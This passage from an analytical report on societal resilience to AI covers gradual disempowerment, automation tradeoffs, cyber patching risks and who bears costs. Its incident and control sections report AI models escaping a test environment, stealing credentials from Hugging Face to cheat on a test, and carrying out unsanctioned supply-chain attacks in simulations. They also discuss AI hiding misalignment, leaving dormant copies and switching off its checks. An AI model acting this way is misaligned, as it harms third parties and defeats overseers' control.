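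1. The economy, culture and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and they also supply the labour and thought that the systems need.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
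5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can spread to the rest.
6. If people lose influence over all of them together, they can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. In the extreme case, they may be unable to meet their basic needs.

Much of the argument depends on the second step. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to educate them and listen to them. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less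 responsive too. In resilience terms, the systems' need for people would be a slow variable, which could fall while elections and courts looked unchanged.

The loss of human influence may be hard to notice because services could improve. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but have a shrinking share of influence. A state at this stage might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services, while its laws became too complex for citizens to criticise without AI. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms even though the economy is rich.

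#### Objections

The most direct objection is that people would still own things. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, argues that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, they argue, people become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the capital before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

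Laws that protect property raise a similar problem. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats legal institutions as a loss that an AI would incur from a conflict with humans. In this formal model, the institutions last only if that loss stays large relative to what the AI can produce. Once people have lost their leverage, laws can bind an AI only if another AI enforces them or a constraint inside the AI does. In the first case, much depends on whether the enforcing AI cares about people, and the second is a form of alignment. Economic growth may not protect people either, because an AI with insatiable goals would want even the small share of the economy that they need.

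The notes on the Alignment Forum also argue that gradual disempowerment is not a separate risk, because the convincing versions either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. It is hard to see why the leaders of a few states and companies, with truthful AI advisers, would compete until they had disempowered themselves. This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence. It matters much less to the choice of what to protect, because an outcome in which only a few hundred owners and officials keep their agency is still a failure for everyone else.

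People might also respond in time, since a slow process leaves room to study and correct it with AI's help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out collective resistance and conflict. That is not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, protest and revolution at some length. They argue that strikes lose force when employers no longer need the strikers, and that AI surveillance may let a state stop unrest before it starts. The disagreement is largely about timing. Jedlička's conflicts could change the outcome if people organise while employers and governments still need them, but people who wait for clear harm may have lost their leverage by then.

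Finally, handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good for people, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. This is a fair reason not to treat every automated decision as a loss, but a weaker reason to oppose letting people take decisions back, because even a well-intentioned adviser can be wrong about what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but they do not show how likely it is or where its threshold lies. They list thresholds among the open research questions and suggest indicators to track in the meantime, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Some of these indicators could mislead. For example, laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI could make a complex law easier for citizens to understand.

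#### Measuring agency in individuals

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied agency on a smaller scale, using an automated tool to assess 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe kind, and it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed.

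Users gave these troubling conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so satisfaction is a poor measure of agency. Sharma and colleagues could see only single chats, which contain little about anyone's influence over a government or an employer. They also measured outcomes instead of abilities. In one example, a person short of time asks an AI to write a public comment, and the comment misstates the person's view. They count this as disempowering, although the person could have written an accurate one.

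#### What experts expect

*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 386 technology experts by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. In the survey, 82% expected AI to have a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years, and 56% expected significantly more advanced AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. About half thought people would be somewhat to very resilient to that, while 45% answered "a little" or "not at all". Many respondents also wrote essays, in which the greatest worry was the loss of human agency.

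These figures show what a group of experts expects, not how resilient anyone is. Respondents had different dates in mind, since 13% placed the change 20 to 30 years away, and "influence, guide or control" covers both a route suggestion and an automatic refusal of parole. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), many respondents wrote that most people would passively accept AI's influence and feel no need to be resilient. The answers about resilience are even harder to interpret, because someone who calmly accepts every automated decision could be judged to have coped well or to have lost their agency, depending on the standard used.

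The essays are more useful than the percentages for deciding what to protect. The lawyer Marc Rotenberg, for example, treats the power to contest a decision as something institutions provide. Individuals cannot be expected to find errors in complex systems on their own, so they need courts, regulators and ombudspersons. On this view, protecting human agency depends partly on protecting institutions, but only those that can overturn a decision.

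### When the goals conflict

In an invented example, a flood brings a benefits agency 60,000 claims in a month instead of the usual 10,000. Each of its 200 caseworkers can decide 50 claims or review 25 appeals a month. Software could decide all the claims in two days but would wrongly refuse 2,400 people. The agency might keep all its caseworkers alongside the software, or cut them to 20 to pay for it.

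| | Caseworkers only | Software and 200 caseworkers | Software and 20 caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided in the first month | 10,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Appeals staff can review per month | None while they decide claims | 5,000 | 500 |
| Claims the agency could decide per month without the software | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Without the software, 50,000 people are still waiting after a month, so refusing to automate would hardly protect them. With the software, the agency could review an appeal from every wrongly refused person in about two weeks if it kept its full staff, but would need nearly five months with 20 caseworkers. Both automated versions keep the agency running through the flood, so anyone assessing only the agency's resilience would rate them equally.

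The smaller staff also makes the change hard to reverse, so the agency would have crossed a threshold even though its service was never interrupted. If the government later decided the software was unfair and switched it off, 20 caseworkers could handle only a tenth of ordinary claims. Claimants would go unpaid for months while the agency recruited and trained people, and a minister who knew that would probably leave the software on.

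*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same trap for whole economies and armies. Each gain in efficiency deepens dependence on AI, until switching it off would destroy people's livelihoods or leave a country unable to defend itself. Pendleton and colleagues similarly worry that as AI replaces infrastructure workers, there will be fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They urge action now, before reversal becomes too expensive.

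Protecting infrastructure can conflict with protecting human agency even when nobody loses a job. In a sudden power shortage, software may have to choose within a second which districts to cut off, and stopping to consult residents would black out the whole city. Residents can debate the rule beforehand and examine its use afterwards, but they cannot contest the decision as it happens, and it would not be sensible to promise them that ability.

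Some measures serve several goals. Caseworkers who can decide claims without software keep payments going during a breakdown, review appeals and allow an agency to abandon the software. But they are expensive and look idle when the software is working, so an agency judged only on cost and speed will be tempted to lay them off.

### Choosing which state to preserve

A resilient system may be one that people would be better off without. In the lake model with inflow, the turbid, algae-filled state has about five times the margin of the clear state, so ranking the two by resilience alone would favor the turbid state.

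A dictatorship can survive strikes, sanctions and failed harvests for decades because its police and censors restore order each time. Police and censors can refuse orders, so a dictatorship that replaced them with AI might become even more resilient. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a state works to preserve itself and treats its citizens as a nuisance to manage. Such a state could rank above all others on the usual measures of resilience.

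Anyone who names a system to protect therefore has to defend the state in which they want to keep it. "The benefits system" could mean the system as it was before the flood, including its old mistakes, or one in which claimants can get a wrong refusal overturned within a month. The first is easier to describe because it already exists. A plan that gives no reasons for its choice will tend to preserve it by default, even though people who did badly under it may not want it back.

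Protecting one system can also mean keeping another easy to displace. Claimants can keep the power to reverse a decision to automate only if the agency can still remove the software. The agency could sign a short contract, keep its records in a format that other programs can read, and have its caseworkers decide a share of claims by hand every month. These measures would make the software easy to replace while keeping payments hard to disrupt.

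## What it is to be protected from: misuse, failure, misalignment or displacement

Suppose a benefits agency stops paying its claimants for a week. Criminals may have used an AI tool to lock its records, which would be misuse. A faulty update may have crashed its software, which would be failure. Or the agency may have told an AI agent to clear a backlog, and the agent may have switched off the checks that slowed it down and corrupted the accounts, which would be misalignment. Claimants miss the same rent payment in all three cases, and the agency can reduce the harm without knowing the cause, for example by keeping cash for emergency payments. Prevention depends more on the cause, because stronger passwords would not prevent a faulty update and careful testing of updates would not have stopped the agent.

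Displacement rarely stops payments for a week. The agency that cut its caseworkers from 200 to 20 kept making payments throughout, and the only thing it lost was the ability to operate without its software.

### The four disturbances compared

| | Misuse | Technical failure | Misalignment | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A person who wants to do harm | A fault or mistake that nobody intended | An AI system pursuing an unintended goal | Many separate decisions to use AI instead of people |
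| Speed | Minutes to weeks once an attack begins | As fast as the fault spreads, or months of slow drift | Hours or days in the open, perhaps much longer if the system hides it | Mostly years |
| Warning signs | Probing of networks, stolen passwords for sale | Near misses, rising error rates | Rule-breaking in tests, which a capable system may conceal | Less hiring, fewer people who can do the work by hand |
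| Does the threat of punishment deter it? | Sometimes, if attackers expect to be caught | It can make suppliers more careful | It can make developers more careful | No, because usually nobody has broken a law |
| Recovery | Remove the attacker and restore the service | Undo the change and repair the damage | Contain the system, find any copies and correct it before reconnecting | Build a new arrangement |

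Attackers look for the weakest target, unlike technical faults. If one hospital in a hundred has not fixed a known security flaw, a fault that strikes one hospital at random has a 1% chance of hitting it, but an attacker who scans all hundred will probably find it. A misaligned AI system could search in the same way. Records of past breakdowns are therefore a fair guide to future technical failures but not to attacks.

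Threats of punishment work, at best, on people. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that credible ways to contain an AI system, and preparation for the consequences, might deter it from trying to escape human control by making it less sure that a takeover would succeed. The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead and weighs its chances, and such a system might respond by waiting longer and hiding better.

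Recovery also takes an extra step when the cause is an AI system that resists removal. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing such a system from neutralising it, because people who lift the containment too early have to start again. The system may have left dormant copies of itself on other devices. By contrast, technicians dealing with a faulty update can stop once the repaired machines run properly.

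Failure and misalignment are less distinct than they appear in the table. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, class misalignment as one kind of malfunction and call the rest "pure malfunctions". They argue that pure malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved alignment, so a plan that deals only with misalignment would not cover them. Operators can take some precautions against both, such as keeping AI out of the most critical settings, limiting what it can reach, and giving it only the permissions its task requires.

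Stix and colleagues also grade loss of control by how severe it is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it at a high cost, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent outcomes such as human extinction. Anyone claiming resilience has to specify which of these they mean. A hospital's ability to cope with a deviation is little evidence of how it would fare in a bounded loss of control. Nobody can be resilient to extinction, so the only options for strict loss of control are to prevent it or to make it containable.

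### Short shocks and lasting pressure

Ecologists call a short shock a pulse and a lasting pressure a press. Bender, Case and Gilpin introduced the terms in 1984 for two kinds of experiment. In a pulse experiment, a researcher might remove half the snails from a pond once and see whether their numbers recover. In a press experiment, the researcher keeps removing snails to hold their numbers down and sees at what levels the populations of other species settle. In the lake model, a storm that washes in phosphorus is a pulse, and a lasting rise in the inflow is a press.

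Recovery time is a sensible measure after a pulse (a short disturbance). During a press (a sustained one), the system can't return to its earlier state until the pressure lifts, so it is more useful to ask where it settles and whether it crosses a threshold on the way. Most attacks, breakdowns and incidents with misaligned AI begin as pulses, but a lasting rise in the number of attacks acts as a press because staff never get the quiet months they would normally use to rebuild.

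Displacement is mostly a press, as a small calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a factory closure puts 9% of a town's workers out of a job at once, and each month 10% of those without work find some. Within two years, fewer than 1% are still looking. Now suppose that nobody closes a factory, but every month AI replaces 1% of the people in work. If those without work find jobs at the same rate as before, the share out of work climbs towards

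*u* = 1% / (1% + 10%) ≈ 9%

and stays there for as long as the replacement continues. Each person is out of work for ten months on average in both towns. A fund that pays everyone's benefits for two years would carry the first town through, but in the second it would run out with the problem as large as ever.

Even if the replacement stopped, the second town would not go back to how it was. Employers would have reorganised their work around AI, colleges would have closed courses, and people would have taken different jobs or moved away. Many residents might also prefer the cheaper services. Recovery from displacement can therefore only mean reaching a new arrangement that people have reason to accept, with enough income and enough say over the decisions that affect them. Anyone who claims resilience to displacement has to describe that arrangement.

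A press can also act on a slow variable, such as the number of caseworkers who can decide claims by hand. As displacement reduces that number, the agency can withstand only shorter software outages.

### The same damage, different prevention

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database that does not represent the OECD's official view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded private code. A criminal gang could have done the same damage,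 and Hugging Face would have had to make much the same repairs.

However, nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. Vetting customers, refusing harmful requests and prosecuting offenders are ways to stop a person with bad intentions, and no such person was involved here. Prevention depended on how OpenAI trained, confined and monitored its models. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm more than three weeks before the worst of the activity, and that on-call staff decided not to stop the test. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training after they exploited weaknesses in their environment, which may have reinforced that behaviour.

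How people classify an incident affects what they repair. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A company that records such an incident only as a break-in will fix the vulnerability the models used, but may leave in place the training that taught them to look for vulnerabilities.

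The distinction matters less for potential victims. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A hospital that replaces leaked passwords shuts out both criminals and stray AI agents. It can reasonably claim resilience to "intrusion" without specifying who or what the intruder is, whereas a developer can't make a similar claim about prevention.

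During the Hugging Face incident, the company's response team first turned to an AI lab's model for help, but the model's guardrails against hacking, meant to prevent misuse, hindered the work, according to Fortune (2026). The team ended up using an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### When protection causes a failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that watches customers' computers for signs of intrusion. The software runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, where it can detect attacks that an ordinary program would miss. A fault in the kernel can also crash the whole machine, and Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines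 could not start up far enough to receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

Sending the latest defences to every computer at once makes sense against attackers, who may strike within hours of finding a new method, but it also sends any mistake to every computer. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the rest would have gone without the new defences a little longer.

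AI has made this tradeoff harder by finding flaws faster than people used to. Major suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand in one month, according to a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Every patch changes a working system and may break it.

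Rushed fixes for flaws that AI had helped to find seem to have caused one outage in November 2026. The flaws were sweeping ones in PHP, a programming language behind websites around the world. When the US National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified information, the director of national intelligence said that patching had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) lists that outage with others at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network fault caused the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. The case for a link to AI therefore rests on one official's account of the National Security Agency outage,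 which connects it to AI only indirectly, through the patching.

An invented example shows why faster attackers could still lead to more outages of this kind. An agency has a new patch that, if installed untested, has a 2% chance of bringing down its payments. Each day of testing halves that chance but leaves the flaw open, with a 0.5% chance of an attack that would do the same damage. The total risk after *d* days of testing is roughly

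2% × 0.5^*d* + 0.5% × *d*

The combined risk from an attack and a bad patch is lowest, at 1.5%, if the agency waits one or two days before installing the patch. If AI raises the daily chance of an attack to 2%, any delay increases the combined risk, so the agency should install the patch immediately and accept a 2% risk, all of which now comes from the patch. Although the agency has made the best choice in both cases, its patches have become two to four times as likely to stop payments. A reliable way to undo a bad patch within minutes would help the agency more than a better estimate of the odds.

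#### AI defenders with wide access

Many organisations hope that AI will also do the defending. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that places the company's most capable cyber models in security firms' products and operations, so that more organisations can find and fix serious flaws quickly. An AI system may need access to every computer in a hospital to protect them all, so a misaligned one would already have the access that an outside attacker would have to gain.

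That worry has some experimental support. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Such attacks tamper with software that others rely on. The simulations don't show how often a deployed defender would do this, but they are a good reason to limit what a defender can do on its own.

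Limits on defensive AI also have drawbacks. In September 2026, Martin reported a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks will probably grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace. An attacker loses little if a tool breaks the target's network, while a defender has to keep it running. A hospital might let its AI defender disconnect a single computer immediately but require a person's approval before it disconnects a hundred. This arrangement would stop small intrusions quickly and large ones more slowly, and a misaligned defender that kept within those permissions could do only limited damage.

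#### Measures against disturbances

The marks below are judgements about typical cases, with a short reason where the effect depends on circumstances or is harmful.

| Measure | Misuse | Technical failure | Misalignment | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security software that updates every computer at once | Helps | Harms: one fault reaches every computer | Helps against break-ins | No effect |
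| Immediate patching with little testing | Helps | Harms: more faulty patches get through | Helps against break-ins | No effect |
| AI models that refuse hacking requests | Helps | No effect | Harms if victims need the model to respond | No effect |
| AI defenders with wide access | Helps | Harms: their mistakes spread | Harms: a misaligned defender is already inside | Harms if they replace security staff |
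| Prosecution of attackers | Helps | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Several suppliers with different software | Helps: one flaw opens fewer systems | Helps | Helps if the models differ enough | No effect |
| Staff who can work without AI | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps: keeps jobs and skills |
| Income support for people who lose work | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps |

A government that adopted the first five measures could describe itself as resilient to AI and yet be more exposed to technical failure than before. Keeping staff who can work without AI is the only one of the eight measures that helps in every column.

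### Surviving the emergency measures

The response to an incident can be as disruptive as the incident. Gruetzemacher considers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would require extreme sacrifices. To contain them, officials would target what the systems need to keep operating, including data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. The mildest measures isolate particular systems or trip an automatic kill switch. More severe ones shut down networks and cut off computing power. At the extreme, officials would shut down electricity and production and accept catastrophic harm to prevent something worse.

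For a hospital, an official order to disconnect is a disturbance with a size and a duration, like an attack. The hospital's resilience claim might therefore read: "The emergency department will keep admitting patients for 72 hours if the government shuts down the internet and all outside AI services." This is harder than surviving an attack on one hospital, because the order would affect every hospital at once and none could send patients to a neighbour with working systems.

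Gruetzemacher argues that preparing for shutdowns would also make officials more willing to order them when necessary, and gives priority to food supplies, medicines and backup power. A simple calculation supports the logic. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the harm if a real incident continues, and *C* the harm from a shutdown. If a shutdown would certainly end the incident, it does less expected harm than waiting when

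*p* > *C*/*L*

If a shutdown would do a tenth as much harm as the incident it would prevent, officials should order one once they think the incident is more than 10% likely. Stocks of food and medicine that halve the harm from a shutdown lower that threshold to 5%.

The same formula also shows a drawback. Of the alarms that are 5% likely to be real, nineteen in twenty are false. Each false alarm now costs half as much, but officials would respond to more of them, so the total cost could rise. A government might also use a well-rehearsed power to cut networks for other purposes, such as silencing a protest. Better preparation for shutdowns therefore needs to come with better detection, which Gruetzemacher leaves outside the framework, and firm rules about who may order a shutdown.

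The framework also prescribes different responses for different causes. If an AI system is deliberately undermining human control, it calls for planned steps of increasing severity. If people lose control by accident, for example because several AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, it calls for circuit breakers, which are automatic interruptions like the trading halts in financial markets. That works for a pulse, since the interaction stops when the breaker cuts the connection. Gruetzemacher also counts gradual disempowerment as accidental, but a circuit breaker seems much less useful in that case. It can switch the software off for a day, but it can't restore the skills people have lost, and the pressure to use AI resumes when the software comes back on.

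### Why a claim needs a date

A network that could withstand every AI-assisted attack in April 2026 might not have withstood those in December. AISI tests AI models by letting them attack simulated company networks without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the April test, on a network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second.

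The institute then built harder networks. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the hardest of these, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

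| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The Last Ones: small and weakly defended | Zero Energy: stronger security controls |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Security team fighting back | No | No |
| Help at the start | Access to the network | A head start from a setup error |
| Result | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 |

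The two success rates can't be compared directly because the networks differ. But the later models succeeded more often on a harder network, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so the setup error alone did not make Zero Energy easy. This is strong evidence that attackers' potential abilities grew quickly. It is weaker evidence about the risk to any particular hospital, because the December models ran with their safeguards against hacking switched off, which users of the public version could not simply do themselves, and a real security team might have noticed them.

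Even specialists misjudged the pace of progress. AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman concedes that the company underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities before the Hugging Face incident.

A claim about resilience over two years depends heavily on forecasts. AISI tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since beaten that trend. Over two years, the length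 would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. Longer tasks don't translate directly into more damage, but a hospital that planned on the first estimate would have prepared for a much weaker attacker than the second implies.

Warnings need a date for the same reason. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* names a system (the UK's critical infrastructure), a disturbance (AI-powered attacks) and a period (within two years). In early November 2026, officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. None of the weaknesses involved was new, so ordinary precautions still mattered. After the December test, the agency told organisations to reassess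 their resilience, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A hospital could include such reviews in its claim by promising to withstand "attacks that AI models available in December 2026 can carry out" and renewing the promise every six months.

#### The adaptation buffer

Defenders get some time to prepare if only a few companies have a dangerous capability at first. In a 2025 essay, AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner argued that governments can't permanently keep such a capability from most people, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling, and that they should use the buffer to strengthen society's defences. Strengthening these defences is adaptation to AI, meaning changes in society that reduce the harm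 from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

The buffer for hacking abilities looks short. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, models anyone can download lagged the most capable ones by six to ten months, and AISI later measured a narrower gap. AISI cautions that this lag doesn't predict how soon downloadable models will match the most recent jumps. If the buffer is eight months and a hospital needs fourteen to replace its oldest computers, the hospital would have to start six months before the capability first appears, based on a forecast. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* similarly describes a limited window before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread.

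Toner's idea of a buffer suits misuse because the danger grows as more people gain a capability. Displacement depends more on when employers adopt AI than on when they could. With misalignment, the first model to have a capability may also be the first to cause harm with it. Hugging Face had no buffer, because OpenAI had never released the model that did most to break into its systems.

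## Who benefits, who bears the cost and who decides

Time to prepare for a new AI capability helps some people more than others. A large bank may get early access to the AI models that are best at finding flaws in its software, while a village clinic has to wait for its supplier to send an update. The question "resilience for whom?" draws attention to such differences, but it does not distinguish between three groups: the people for whom a system keeps working, the people who supply the money or work or carry the remaining risk, and the people who choose the goal and therefore which risks nobody will address.

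A household that buys its own generator makes the decision, pays for it and benefits from it, so it doesn't need to distinguish these roles. Problems start when the roles are split among different people.

### Farmers, graziers and governments

In the lake districts that Carpenter and colleagues studied, farmers largely determine how much phosphorus builds up in the soil, and everyone who uses the lake lives with the result. Water treatment costs more, fish die and people lose a place for recreation. The farms may be barely affected, because they can use groundwater and rely on the lake only to carry away waste. The lost fresh water is often worth a lot compared with what the farms produce.

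This gives farmers little reason to change. An early project at Lake Mendota tried to cut runoff from the steepest surrounding land, but farmers had no strong motive to take part and runoff fell only slightly. A project that began in 1998 offered to share farmers' costs, so the public, which would benefit from a cleaner lake, paid part of them.

In the Australian rangelands, graziers mostly bear the results of their own choices. A grazier who keeps too many sheep loses grass and, later, wool. But for 90 years, until 1968, government policy limited those choices by dividing large holdings into blocks so small that leaseholders could make a living only by stocking them heavily. Aboriginal people, whose burning had kept the country open and grassy, had lost the land to the graziers.

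### Who sets the terms

Lebel and colleagues' question "who decides?" matters because whoever decides often determines who benefits and who bears the cost. On the Great Barrier Reef, the federal government compensated commercial fishers for the fishing closures, which passed some of the cost to taxpayers. Choosing who should pay was a separate decision from protecting the reef, and the government could have left the fishers to bear the loss.

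Meerow and Newell cite work by Adger and Vale suggesting that decision-makers care more about their own short-term interests than about the long-term good of the most vulnerable. Decision-makers also choose which areas count as part of "the city", and if they leave out a suburb, its losses no longer count against the plan.

Even honest decision-makers tend to favour what their organisation exists to do. In the Los Angeles example, a public works department would put new green space where floods threaten, while a parks charity would put it where people have the fewest parks. Each could publish an accurate map of where green space would do most for resilience. Meerow and Newell suggest asking a wide range of people to weight the aims and then combining the maps. That is fairer than letting one organisation choose, but somebody still has to decide whom to ask.

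Cutter points out that the chosen meaning of resilience shapes what people measure. This suggests that whoever picks the measure may settle the outcome before anyone has discussed the options.

### The average household and the worst-off

In an invented example, a storm cuts off power to 1,000 households. The 900 in town get it back after 2 days, while the 100 on outlying farms wait 20 days. The average outage is

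0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 days

The power company can afford only one improvement. A second repair crew would cut the outage in town to 1 day, and a sturdier rural line would cut the outage on the farms to 12 days.

| | No improvement | Town crew | Rural line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage in town | 2 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| Outage on farms | 20 days | 20 days | 12 days |
| Average outage | 3.8 days | 2.9 days | 3.0 days |
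| Longest outage | 20 days | 20 days | 12 days |

The crew saves an average of 0.9 days and the line saves 0.8, so a company that looks only at the average will hire the crew, but a rule that protects the worst-off households favours the line. Engineers' usual measure of lost service gives the same ranking as the average because it adds up the days regardless of who loses them.

However, the case for the crew is fragile. It fails if a day without power does over 12.5% more harm on a farm than in town, since 0.8 × 1.125 = 0.9. It also assumes that the twentieth day is no worse than the first, although by then the food has spoiled and the generator may have run out of fuel. If harm grows with the square of an outage's length, average harm falls from 43.6 units to 40.9 with the crew and to 18 with the line, so the line prevents more than nine times as much harm as the crew.

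The result also depends on who pays and who decides. If every household pays the same surcharge, either the farms help pay for a crew that does nothing for them, or the town pays nine-tenths of the cost of a line it doesn't need. If the households vote and each considers only its own supply, the crew wins by 900 votes to 100. A regulator who fined the company heavily for any outage longer than 14 days would probably get the line built.

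### Workers who are exposed and poorly placed to adapt

Averages can mislead about jobs in the same way. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, compared 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the US workforce. They used an existing estimate of each occupation's exposure to AI, roughly the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up considerably. They then built an index of "adaptive capacity", which measures how well an occupation's workers could cope with and recover from losing their jobs, rather than their resilience.

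It has four components:

| Component | What it measures | Why it matters after a job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Typical wealth that workers can readily spend, minus unsecured debts | People can search for longer before taking a job |
| Skills | Similarity to the skills of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones | People lose less of what they have learned |
| Location | Density of jobs in the areas where the workers are | More openings are within reach |
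| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score | Older people are less likely to find work again |

To combine them, Manning and Aguirre expressed each component as a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and took the mean:

(*z*(savings) + *z*(skills) + *z*(location) − *z*(age)) / 4

They then ranked the occupations from 0 to 100%. Secretaries score 14%, meaning the average secretary is better placed than only 14% of US workers.

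More exposed workers tend to be better placed to adapt, with a correlation of 0.5 between exposure and adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Web designers, for example, are even more exposed than secretaries but rank at the top for adaptive capacity.

In the workforce studied, 6.1 million people (4.2%) are in both the most exposed quarter and the least adaptable quarter. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, there would be about nine million. Three of the ten occupations in this group make up more than four-fifths of it: general office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants outside law, medicine and executive offices (1.7 million), and medical secretaries (831,000). Counting the least adaptable 30% of workers instead of 25% would add receptionists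 and three smaller occupations, raising the total to about 7.4 million.

Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, add that 86% of the 6.1 million workers are women. These workers' share of local jobs is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. Large cities have more of these workers in total. The share varies modestly between places, and is between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten urban areas.

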